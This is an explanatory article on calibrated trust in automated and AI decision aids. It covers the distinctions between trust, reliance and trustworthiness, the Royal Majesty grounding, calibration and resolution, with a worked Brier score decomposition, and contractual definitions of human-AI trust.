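# Calibrated trust between human operators and AI decision aids

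## Operators, decision aids, and the difference between trust and reliance

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the trusted person or system can do. Researchers who study how people work with automated systems use the phrase for a practical aim, which is that people should follow a machine's advice when it is good and set it aside when it is bad. The research began with cockpits, control rooms and ships' bridges, and now includes software that uses artificial intelligence (AI).

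A decision aid is a system that recommends, predicts or classifies but leaves the decision to a person, called the operator. In breast cancer screening, for example, an AI program can read a mammogram, mark suspicious areas and attach a score. A radiologist looks at the same image and decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. She may agree with the program, overrule it, or look again at an area she had passed over. If she accepts a mark on healthy tissue, a healthy woman has unnecessary tests, and if she dismisses a correct mark, she misses a tumour. Her judgment is needed because the program sometimes errs, and she usually has to decide without knowing whether it has.

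The older literature uses the wider term "automation". Much of the later work builds on *Trust in automation*, a review by John Lee and Katrina See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They define automation as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. An autopilot that steers a ship fits this definition but is not a decision aid. A screen that shows the officer on watch the ship's position is much closer to one, because the officer still has to decide what to do.

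### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers use separate words for three things that "doctors trust the program" can mean: that doctors think well of the program, that they follow its recommendations, or, in careless usage, that the program is good.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a piece of automation, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's advice, whatever the operator thinks of it. Trustworthiness is the aid's actual capacity to do what people trust it to do, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the aid.

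Lee and See explain how attitude and behaviour connect using a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a thing shape a person's attitude to it, the attitude shapes what the person intends to do, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. If the system also has a fault the operator doesn't know about, then the operator trusts an untrustworthy system but doesn't rely on it.

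Programmers show the opposite case, reliance without trust. Many now write code with AI assistants that suggest the next lines, and Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, point out that many developers distrust the accuracy of these assistants but adopt them anyway. A developer with a deadline may accept a function she has doubts about. If the function has a bug, she has relied on something that she did not trust and that did not deserve her trust. Baltes and colleagues raise the point because several studies, with co-authors from Microsoft, Google and Amazon among others, had treated adoption, or the share of suggestions that developers accept, as a measure of trust. But that share can also change with time pressure, the task, and how serious a mistake would be.

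Trustworthiness on its own is easy to picture: a sound instrument that the operators doubt and leave switched off.

### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the standard names for the two ways of going wrong, misuse and disuse. They define use as the operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead operators to monitor the system poorly or can bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Misuse need not be reckless, and Lee and See describe people who inadvertently violate a critical assumption of the system.

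According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly starts with false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one case in a thousand has a fault, and an alarm catches nearly every fault but also goes off in 5 percent of healthy cases. Over a thousand cases, it will sound about 51 times, and about 50 of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about 98 percent of the times it sounds, so her disuse is understandable, but it is still a mistake because she will miss the real fault.

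Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so a failure that looks like the operator's may have begun with how the system was designed. The vocabulary soon spread from automation in general to automated advice. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, applied both "misuse" and "disuse" to automated aids.

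### The Royal Majesty

Lee and See open their review with examples of each failure. One case of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 and ran aground off Nantucket the following night, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the accident in its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

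About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose. The receiver could no longer fix a position from the satellites and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point and the ship's speed and heading, without correcting for wind or current. The receiver also flagged its data as invalid, but the manufacturer of the autopilot had not programmed it to check for the flag, so it kept steering by the estimated positions while the wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest.

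The receiver warned the crew with a one-second series of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR", shown in small characters on its own screen in the chart room behind the console. The officers knew what the letters meant but did not see them. Every hour they plotted the ship's position on a chart by hand, but they took the positions from the GPS, so this was not an independent check. They seem to have depended on a separate alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS was also doing dead reckoning, from the same speed and compass readings, the two positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent.

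The officers had other evidence that evening. The chief officer saw a radar target about when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy without confirming it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who had the next watch, never saw the following buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported high red lights, which turned out to be on Nantucket, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. According to the NTSB, the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours. Lee and See, who mention the accident in one sentence, say the ship drifted for 24.

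The officers' trust had grounds. The navigation system had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought that this record may have persuaded them that they no longer needed the traditional comparison of two independent sources. They had a second source on board. An older radio navigation system, Loran-C, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and investigators found no evidence that it had malfunctioned at any point in the voyage. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to square with where the ship ended up. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. So the officers relied on an instrument that had stopped being trustworthy and neglected one that was trustworthy all along. (Loran-C is not quite a case of trustworthiness alone, since the second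 officer knew that it was accurate in those waters. He just thought of it as the backup.)

The NTSB's statement of the probable cause lists "overreliance" first, which is a behaviour. The officers' trust in the GPS is a fair inference from testimony suggesting that they thought it better than the other instruments on board. The statement also covers the bridge system's design, its operating procedures and the crew's training. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, adds that the autopilot's manufacturer offered classroom and simulator training and that the ship's owner had not bought any. Much of this misuse seems to have resulted from abuse, in Parasuraman and Riley's sense.

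### The paper mills

The disuse case comes from the 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* by Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School, who studied workplaces that were bringing in computers. According to Lee and See's summary, some operators at the paper mills rejected the automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

Reviews of the book written at the time help explain the rejection. Management Today's *I wouldn't bank on IT* (1988) describes a "crisis of trust" at three pulp mills. Operators who used to walk the floor now sat in front of screens, unsure what the symbols stood for or what pressing a button actually did in the mill. They made do with closed-circuit television so they could at least watch the floor. That seems a reasonable response to losing their usual way of checking whether the machine was right.

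The literature's stock example of disuse comes from this industry, but not everyone at the mills reacted alike. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, some workers came to depend on a computer they did not trust, which is another case of reliance without trust. Others learned to rely on it so completely that they could not recognise a real problem on the floor unless it showed up on their screens, which is misuse.

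The mills are a weaker example than the Royal Majesty. The operators' behaviour was disuse only if the controllers were worth using, and people who tell the story usually assume they were. If the controllers were bad, rejecting them was good judgement. The Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal, which showed that the crew's reliance was misplaced.

### Trust between people

Most accounts of trust in machines borrow from accounts of trust between people, usually from a paper on managers and employees. That paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to another's actions. The willingness is based on an expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trusting party, and it does not depend on being able to monitor or control the other.

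This willingness rests on three grounds. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a manager may trust an employee with technical analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues use the example of a mentor to show that a person can have some of these qualities without the others. A mentor who is honest but knows nothing about the company is little help. A mentor who is both honest and knowledgeable may still have no particular attachment to the junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes to them. A well-meaning mentor who lacks ability can seriously damage a career. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything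 about the other party.

The model separates trust, which is the willingness to take a risk, from the act of taking it, much as automation researchers do. Mayer and colleagues propose that a person compares their trust with the risk they see in the situation and acts if the trust is greater. A good outcome then raises their opinion of the other party's ability, benevolence or integrity, and a bad one lowers it. Trust also differs from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, which is why employees don't want to bring him any.

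Ability applies easily to a decision aid, but benevolence and integrity are harder to apply, since it is unclear what it would mean for a mammogram program to have good intentions toward the radiologist. Mayer and colleagues also restrict their definition of trust to a party whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition". In one of their examples, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because the weather is no "other party". They argue that forecasters do not change this, because forecasters supply data and do not control the rain, so their accuracy affects how the farmer sees the risk. A decision aid is similar to a forecaster, since it does not control whether the patient has cancer. Read strictly, the most widely used definition of trust may therefore not cover the radiologist's case. However, the restriction concerns how the truster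 *perceives* the other party, and some people may well perceive software as having a will of its own.

Lee and See avoid the difficulty by writing "agent" where Mayer and colleagues refer to a party with volition. They also define trust as an attitude that precedes any intention, rather than as a willingness, so as not to confuse its effects with those of workload or the operator's confidence in her own skill. Other writers have revised the definition differently, and they disagree about whether trust is an attitude, a belief that a system will keep to some contract, or something so habitual that people notice it only when it fails. They also disagree about whether people trust the program or the institutions behind it. Some philosophers follow Annette Baier in holding that trust can be betrayed while mere reliance can only be disappointed, and they doubt that a program can be an object of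 trust at all.

The remaining dispute is over what makes trust appropriate. One answer is calibration, meaning that trust should match capability. But a radiologist might arrive at the right level of trust in a program by luck, with no evidence about it. Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers would call her trust well-grounded but not justified.

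## Trust as an attitude: calibration, resolution and specificity

The usual list of ways in which trust can match a machine or fail to comes from a review by Lee and See, which distinguishes calibration, resolution and specificity. According to Baltes and colleagues, people cite the review mostly for these distinctions, which take up about a page. The rest explains what kind of thing trust is and what information it depends on, an account Lee later revised with Erin Chiou. This section starts with that account because an operator's trust can only follow an aid's capability if she can learn what that capability is.

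### Why an attitude

When Lee and See wrote, researchers defined trust in incompatible ways. The psychologist Julian Rotter had called it an expectancy that one can rely on another person's word. Mayer and colleagues called it a willingness to be vulnerable. Others called it the state of vulnerability a person enters by depending on someone. Studies of "trust" could therefore be about people's expectations, intentions or situations, and their results need not agree.

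Lee and See's remedy was to give each definition its own place in Ajzen and Fishbein's chain from beliefs to behaviour. They used "trust" only for the attitude, meaning the operator's evaluation of the aid, which comes partly from feeling.

One reason to treat trust as an attitude, rather than as an intention or behaviour, is that other things also shape intentions and behaviour. The best documented is self-confidence. Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators tended to choose manual control when they trusted the automation little and themselves a lot, and the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. Two operators with the same trust in a machine may therefore use it differently. Their self-confidence may also be unfounded. Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) found that people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed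 exactly as well. Operators may also hand control to a machine they doubt, just to find out what it will do.

The separation is not complete. When Kantowitz and colleagues (1997) tested a car navigation aid that made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it and relied on it less than drivers in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence seems to have affected trust as well as reliance.

Lee and See treat trust as more than a belief, such as the belief that the aid is right nine times in ten, because people feel trust as well as think about it. They describe three processes, the first of which is analytic, where the operator reasons from evidence about the machine. In the analogical process, she relies on categories, rules and reputation, which takes less effort but makes her easier to mislead. In an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995), false alarms slowed people's responses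 to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect. In the affective process, the operator reacts emotionally when the machine meets or violates her expectations. Lee and See think this reaction influences the other two processes more than they influence it.

Part of their evidence comes from neurology. In a gambling task, healthy players showed a physical response, measured at the skin, before risky choices, and began to avoid those choices before they recognised them as risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex played much worse, although such patients keep their ability to reason. The gambling studies did not involve relying on a machine, so they apply to trust in automation only by analogy. Studies of displays are more directly relevant. Pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures,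 and a research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author, though the photograph did not make it more accurate. Trust can therefore rise or fall when the capability of the trusted thing has not changed, which makes it harder to match trust to capability.

Lee and See also argue that trust matters only when an operator depends on an aid for some goal and cannot fully evaluate every option herself. A radiologist who had time to analyse every image as thoroughly as the program does, for example, would not need to trust it. Trust guides people when a system is too complex for them to understand completely and no procedure covers the situation.

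### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information that trust is based on into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. A radiologist using a decision aid might know its record at her own clinic, something about how it arrives at a score, and which patients its designers built it for.

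These headings correspond to the three grounds of trust that Mayer and colleagues proposed for people, with performance in place of ability, process in place of integrity and purpose in place of benevolence. The last substitution is the hardest to justify, because Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions. They argue that it embodies the intentions of its designers. This preserves the parallel, but it means that an operator who trusts a program because of its purpose is partly trusting the people who made it.

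Drawing on research on couples, Muir expected the bases of trust in a machine to develop in a fixed order, in which a person first finds a partner predictable, then dependable, and finally has faith in them. Muir and Moray's experiments with a simulated industrial process, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), did not support this. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with faith, and dependability and then predictability became important later. Lee and See conclude in their review that the bases are kinds of information, not stages, so trust starts from whatever the operator learns first. With a new machine this is often a statement of its purpose, so a manual can lead an operator to trust a decision aid long before she knows how often it is wrong.

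As operators gain experience, performance also starts to affect their trust, although they don't simply average it. In the same experiments, trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered them, even if it didn't affect the overall result. Other studies in the review found that a small fault with unpredictable effects hurt trust more than a large but constant error. This is sensible, because a user can subtract two kilos from the reading of scales that are always two kilos heavy, but can't correct scales whose error varies unpredictably by half a kilo. People also continue to rely on faulty automation when they already know about the fault.

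Trust with several bases tends to be more robust than trust with one, according to the literature Lee and See draw on. An operator may infer from an aid's good record that its method is sound, and she may use her knowledge of the method to predict how the aid will do on a new kind of case. If these inferences conflict with what she observes, her trust falls. An operator who knows only the record can't predict from the method, and her trust is more likely to collapse at the first surprising error.

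Process is the difficult basis for trust when software is complicated. Lee and See describe a conflict between making automation trustworthy, meaning that it performs well, and making it "trustable", meaning that operators can tell how far to trust it. Good performance sometimes requires algorithms that are extremely hard to understand, so Lee and See suggest that a simpler and less capable system might be better in some circumstances, though they do not say how often. Explaining an AI system's output is one attempt to avoid choosing between performance and ease of understanding. Baltes and colleagues report that explanations do not consistently increase trust and in many cases decrease it. A decrease is not necessarily bad, because an explanation that exposes an error should lower trust. The more worrying result in their review is that people sometimes trust a system because of an explanation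 that only seems to explain its output. Lee and See's advice to designers begins with "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

### Calibration and resolution

Lee and See define calibration as how closely a person's trust in automation matches the automation's capabilities. They take the idea from a 1987 paper by Muir and from Lee's later work with Moray. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capabilities and may lead to misuse. Undertrust, which they call "distrust", falls short of those capabilities and may lead to disuse.

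Their diagram is a square graph with capability, which they equate with trustworthiness, along the bottom and trust up the side. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. An operator whose trust lies above the line overtrusts the system, and one whose trust lies below it undertrusts it.

Resolution, which Lee and See credit to Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998), is how precisely a judgement of trust differentiates levels of capability. On the graph, resolution is good when a range of capability corresponds to an equal range of trust, and poor when a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do changes the operator's trust only slightly.

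An operator can appear well calibrated despite poor resolution. If her trust barely changes with the system's capability, her line on a graph of trust against capability is nearly flat, but it still crosses the diagonal, where trust matches capability. A researcher who tested her only at that point would call her well calibrated, even though she overtrusts the system when it is less capable and undertrusts it when it is more capable. Lee and Moray, and later Masalonis, found that some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while other people's changed relatively little.

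High trust is not necessarily poorly calibrated. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a questionnaire meant to identify people prone to complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high scores detected 53.4 percent of its failures, compared with 18.7 percent for those with low scores. Lee and See connect this result with research on trust between people, which found that trusting individuals were no more gullible than others and were better at predicting who deserved trust. They suggest that such people may adjust their trust more readily, but say this needs further investigation.

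The first of two difficulties with the graph is its scale. The diagonal is meaningful only if trust and capability have the same units, and attitudes are not measured in percentages. A researcher can ask an operator to rate her trust from 1 to 7, but nobody knows which rating corresponds to an aid that is right 80 percent of the time. The researcher can instead ask how often she expects the aid to be right and compare her answer with the aid's record. In Lee and See's terms, however, that answer is a belief, which comes before trust in the chain. Computing calibration from such answers therefore assumes that the attitude follows the belief.

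The other difficulty is that how much trust a system's capability warrants depends on what the user can do about its mistakes. Scales that always read two kilos heavy are less accurate than scales that are off by a varying half-kilo, but they are more useful to someone who knows about the error. The evidence also suggests that trust doesn't change in proportion to reliability. Several studies found that trust declines quite rapidly once reliability falls below a certain level, but they put that level anywhere from 90 to 60 percent, and Lee and See conclude that it depends heavily on the system and the context.

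### Functional and temporal specificity

Functional specificity is the degree to which an operator trusts a system's individual functions or modes separately. Suppose a screening program detects one kind of abnormality very well and another badly. A radiologist with a single opinion of the program may overtrust it on the second kind because it does well on the first. If its mistakes on the second kind annoy her enough, she may start dismissing its advice on the first kind too. Functional specificity prevents both this overtrust and this undertrust.

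Experiments suggest that people can limit their distrust to the part of a system that fails, at least in simple conditions. Lee and Moray, and Muir and Moray, found that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Separate controllers are easy to identify, though, while a person judging the results of a single program may be unable to distinguish between two kinds of image that it processes.

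Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. High temporal specificity prevents outdated trust, such as when the Royal Majesty's officers still trusted their GPS receiver after it had lost the satellite signal. Functional specificity would not have helped them, because they did not know that the receiver had changed modes. The opposite mistake is to keep doubting a system that has improved. Fox and Boehm-Davis (1998) found that people trusted and used automation less if it had been unreliable at first, even after it became more reliable.

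Lee and See also include changes in circumstances under temporal specificity. If an aid works well in clear weather and badly in fog, the operator's trust should fall when the fog arrives, before the aid makes any errors. To adjust her trust in time, she needs to know that there is fog and how it affects the aid.

Lee and Moray found that a first-order differential equation could describe how trust changes after a fault. In the simplest equation of this type, the gap between trust and the aid's accuracy shrinks by a fixed share in each unit of time, so trust changes quickly at first and then more slowly. The speed depends on a time constant, which Lee and See identify with temporal specificity. Suppose an operator's trust matches an aid's accuracy of 95 percent, and the accuracy suddenly drops to 45 percent. If the gap halves each day, her trust falls to 70 percent after one day and 57.5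 percent after two. If she is right 70 percent of the time on her own, she spends the whole first day following advice that is worse than her own judgement. In Lee and Moray's data, the time-series equation accounted for between 60 and 86 percent of the variance in how operators relied on the automation.

A short delay is not always an improvement, because operators see an aid's results, not its capability. An aid that is right 95 percent of the time will make about 35 mistakes in 700 cases. An operator who lost trust after each mistake would be reacting quickly, but usually to chance. Lee and See define temporal specificity by changes in capability, so these reactions would not count, but a run of bad luck and a real decline can look the same to the operator for some time.

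Trust also affects what the operator can observe. If she distrusts a controller and runs the pump by hand, she cannot see how the controller would have performed, so she gets no evidence that could correct her distrust. Small differences in initial trust can grow this way, with one operator using the machine and trusting it more while another avoids it and trusts it less. By contrast, a radiologist whose decision aid marks suspicious areas on an image sees the marks even when she overrules them, but she learns nothing about the program's accuracy unless somebody tells her how the case turned out.

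### A thousand cases

To illustrate these differences, suppose an aid advises on 1,000 cases, each with a right and a wrong answer. The aid is right on 95 percent of the 700 routine cases but only 45 percent of the 300 unusual ones. It therefore gives 665 plus 135, or 800, correct recommendations, an overall accuracy of 80 percent. An operator working alone is right 70 percent of the time on both kinds of case.

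Three operators use this aid. They would perform equally well without it and differ only in what they expect from it. In this calculation, an operator's trust is the share of the aid's recommendations that she expects to be correct.

- Operator A expects the aid to be right 80 percent of the time on every case.
- Operator B expects 95 percent on routine cases and 45 percent on unusual ones.
- Operator C expects 83 percent on routine cases and 73 percent on unusual ones.

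All three are right on average. For C, 83 percent of 700 is 581 and 73 percent of 300 is 219, which add up to 800. If a researcher asked how many of the thousand recommendations would be correct, all three would correctly answer 800.

Suppose each operator follows the aid whenever she trusts it more than herself, that is, whenever she expects it to be right more than 70 percent of the time. A follows it on every case and gets 800 right. C's expectations are both above 70 percent, so she does the same and also gets 800 right. B follows the aid on routine cases, getting 665 right, and decides the unusual ones herself, getting another 210 right, for a total of 875.

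A illustrates what happens without functional specificity, if the two kinds of case call on different functions of the aid. Her trust in the whole system is exactly right and her trust in each function is wrong. She undertrusts the routine function by 15 points and overtrusts the other by 35. Only the second error costs her anything, because she ought to follow the aid on routine cases anyway. (If the aid has only one function and the unusual cases arise from changing circumstances, what she lacks is temporal specificity, and the arithmetic is the same.)

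C trusts the aid less in unusual cases than in routine ones, but not by enough. The aid's capability falls by 50 points and her trust falls by 10, which is poor resolution as Lee and See define it. This does no harm if her own accuracy lies between her two levels of trust, because she will still follow the aid in routine cases and overrule it in unusual ones. If all three operators were right 75 percent of the time on their own, C would follow the aid at 83 percent and overrule it at 73 percent, just as B does, and both would get 890 cases right. A would still get 800.

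Even B accepts the aid's wrong recommendations in 35 routine cases, although she does not overtrust it. She knows that about one routine recommendation in twenty is wrong, but not which one. A person with calibrated trust can therefore still accept bad advice. B cannot achieve appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice case by case. Her expectations might also be right by luck, so some writers require warranted trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness.

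### Murphy's decomposition

Weather forecasters faced a similar problem long before researchers applied the word "resolution" to trust. A forecaster who gives the same probability of rain every day, equal to the local average, is right on average but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) divides a measure called the Brier score into parts that separate this failing from others. The same mathematics applies to A, B and C because each gives a probability that the aid is right.

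The Brier score is the average squared difference between the operator's expectation and the outcome, which is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. If B expects the aid to be right with 95 percent probability, the case adds 0.0025 to the sum being averaged if the aid is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong.

Murphy showed that the score breaks up into three terms:

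Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Let N be the number of cases, Pₖ one of the expectations that the operator uses, nₖ the number of cases for which she uses it, fₖ the share of those cases on which the aid was in fact right, and F the share on which it was right overall. Then:

- Reliability = the sum over k of (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − Pₖ)²
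- Resolution = the sum over k of (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − F)²
- Uncertainty = F × (1 − F)

Reliability is the distance between how often the operator expected the aid to be right and how often it was. Despite its name, it measures error, so zero is the best value. Resolution is the distance between how often the aid was right in each of her categories and how often it was right overall. It is large when she has sorted the cases into groups on which the aid's accuracy differs, and higher values are better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the aid is right overall, which here is 80 percent, so it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for every operator.

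A puts every case into one category, with an expectation of 0.80 and a result of 0.80. Her reliability term and resolution are both zero, which leaves a score of 0.16. B's expectations also match the results, so her reliability term is zero, but she separates the cases into two groups. This gives her a resolution of 0.7 × (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.3 × (0.45 − 0.80)², or 0.0525, and a score of 0.1075. C sorts the cases into the same two groups and so has the same resolution, but her expectations of 0.83 and 0.73 don't match the results. Her reliability term is 0.7 × (0.95 − 0.83)² + 0.3 × (0.45 − 0.73)², or 0.0336, and her score is 0.1411.

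| Operator | Expected, routine | Expected, unusual | Reliability (error) | Resolution | Brier score | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 | 800 |
| B | 95% | 45% | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.1075 | 875 |
| C | 83% | 73% | 0.0336 | 0.0525 | 0.1411 | 800 |

So "resolution" has two meanings. In Murphy's sense, it is how well a person's judgements separate the cases, regardless of the numbers she assigns to them, and C does this as well as B. In Lee and See's sense, it is how much her trust changes as capability changes, and C does this badly. In Murphy's formula, the same shortcoming appears as poor reliability, or miscalibration. Some of the forecasting literature uses names that make the distinction clearer. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* calls Murphy's terms uncertainty, calibration and discrimination.

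Murphy's resolution is closer to what Lee and See call specificity, since a person scores well on it by treating different cases differently, even if she is wrong about which cases the aid handles better. An operator who expected the aid to be right on 45 percent of routine cases and 95 percent of unusual ones would have the same resolution as B, 0.0525. She would follow the aid only on the unusual cases, where it is weak, and get 625 cases right, fewer than the 700 she would get right without it. Her mistake would appear only in the reliability term, which would be 0.25.

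The meaning of "calibration" also varies. By Murphy's measure, A is perfectly calibrated, because the aid is right on 80 percent of the cases to which she assigns 80 percent. On Lee and See's graph, she is calibrated if the graph shows the whole system, but off the diagonal for both kinds of case if it shows them separately. Readers therefore learn little from a report of well-calibrated trust unless they know how finely the study divided the cases.

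C has a better Brier score than A but makes no better decisions, because the score ignores the 70 percent threshold at which advice becomes worth following. The score also cannot be used to compare operators who work with different aids. An operator who expects 99 percent accuracy in every case from an aid that is right 99 percent of the time scores 0.0099, far better than B, without distinguishing the cases where the aid is more reliable from those where it is less so. Real data are also less tidy than two kinds of case with known rates, so researchers usually have to group people's answers into bins before applying Murphy's formulas. According to *Weighted Brier score decompositions*, the resulting estimates are biased and the size of each term is often hard to interpret.

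The decomposition is most useful for deciding what to do about an operator. Siegert shows that the reliability term equals the improvement a forecaster would get from recalibration, which means replacing each stated probability with the rate observed when it was stated. Recalibrating C means reading her 83 percent as 95 and her 73 percent as 45, which makes her forecasts the same as B's. Their scores differ by 0.0336, which is C's reliability term. A trainer could do much the same by showing her the aid's record on each kind of case.

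No such correction would help A. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. A gives the same number every time, and that number is already right on average, so correction would leave it unchanged. She has to learn to tell routine cases from unusual ones, or the aid has to mark them for her. Lee and See accordingly advise designers to show how an aid's past performance depended on the situation. They cite a study by Masalonis in which training on situation-specific reliability made air traffic controllers' trust in their decision aids more appropriate. Even imperfect sorting helps. If B mistook one case in ten of each kind for the other, and the aid's accuracy and her own were the same on those cases as on others of the same kind, she would get 850 right, 50 more than A.

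## Contractual trust and the formal definition of human-AI trust

Lee and See's graph compares how much an operator trusts an aid with how capable the aid is, but it doesn't specify what she trusts the aid to do, or whether she trusts it because it is capable. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues tried to settle both points for researchers in explainable AI, who often gave "trust" as their reason for explaining a model's output but seldom defined it. They define trusting an AI system as believing that it will keep to some contract, and they consider the trust warranted only if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it.

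### Commitments and contracts

The idea of contractual trust comes from the philosophy of trust between people. Katherine Hawley argued in 2014 that we trust people to do something when we think they are committed to it and we rely on them to follow through. We can also rely on something without trusting it, as we do with a shelf, and then we shouldn't feel betrayed if it gives way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells one of Hawley's examples, in which a woman regularly brings too much lunch to work and a colleague eats the leftovers. He relies on her for lunch but doesn't trust her to bring it, because she never committed to feeding him. If the two often eat together and discuss the next day's meal, she may have made a commitment, and he could reasonably feel betrayed if she brought nothing.

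In Hawley's account, trust and distrust both require a commitment, which can be implicit, trivial, unwelcome or part of a role. When two armed strangers meet in a lawless desert, each can try to predict whether the other will shoot. Hawley thought it inappropriate for either to trust or distrust the other not to shoot, because neither has made any commitment.

The term "contractual trust" comes from the philosopher Jonathan Tallant. In *Commitment in Cases of Trust and Distrust*, Tallant (2017) uses it for trusting someone to do a particular thing, such as Tasha trusting Marvin to lock the door, as distinct from Tasha simply trusting Marvin. It doesn't require a written agreement. Tallant also found a gap in Hawley's account. Hilary believes that an online shop will keep its promise to deliver by Christmas, but she buys from a local shop because it is cheaper and she wants to support it.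 By Hawley's definition, she distrusts the online shop because she recognises its commitment but doesn't rely on it, which is plainly wrong. Tallant therefore counts a failure to rely as distrust only when it comes from doubts about the other party.

Business researchers had already used the phrase "contractual trust" more narrowly. In the early 1990s Mari Sako divided trust between firms into three types. *Determinants of Trust in Supplier Relations* (Sako and Helper, 1996) used these types in a survey of just over 1,000 car-parts suppliers in Japan and the United States. Contractual trust concerns whether a partner will carry out its agreements, and competence trust concerns whether it can. Goodwill trust concerns whether it will go beyond the agreement for mutual benefit and refrain from taking unfair advantage. A supplier that withholds vital technical information violates goodwill trust,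 even if it breaks no agreement.

Sako and Jacovi and colleagues both use the term "contractual trust", which is misleading because they mean different things by it. A program has no intention of keeping or breaking its word, so contractual trust in Jacovi and colleagues' sense is mostly a belief about what Sako called competence.

### The definitions

Jacovi and colleagues define their terms for a person H, an AI model M and a contract C:

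- **Trustworthiness:** M is trustworthy to C if it is capable of maintaining C.
- **Human-AI trust:** H trusts M contractually to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.
- **Distrust:** H distrusts M contractually to C if H perceives M as not trustworthy to C and therefore does not accept vulnerability to M's actions.
- **Warranted trust:** H's trust in M is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it. This holds if someone could, in theory, change M's ability to maintain C and thereby change H's trust. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted.

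Similarly, distrust is warranted if it results from the model's inability to maintain the contract. Someone who has never heard of the model neither trusts nor distrusts it.

A contract can cover anything useful that people expect of a model. A hospital might expect a mammogram program to find cancers as reliably as a second radiologist, to work equally well for women of different ages, and to keep the images private. Each expectation is a separate contract, and the program may meet some but not others. Each of the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI can also serve as a contract. A contract includes the context, because a model trained on one type of medical sample may do badly on others.

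Dividing trust like this serves much the same purpose as functional specificity. Jacovi and colleagues cite Robert Hoffman, who was confident that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally confident that it would crash on long ones. A single measure of his trust in the software would capture neither expectation.

The definition of trust combines a belief with an acceptance of vulnerability, and an experiment suggests that one can change without the other. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) report in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that Bauhs and Cooke found in 1994 that information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

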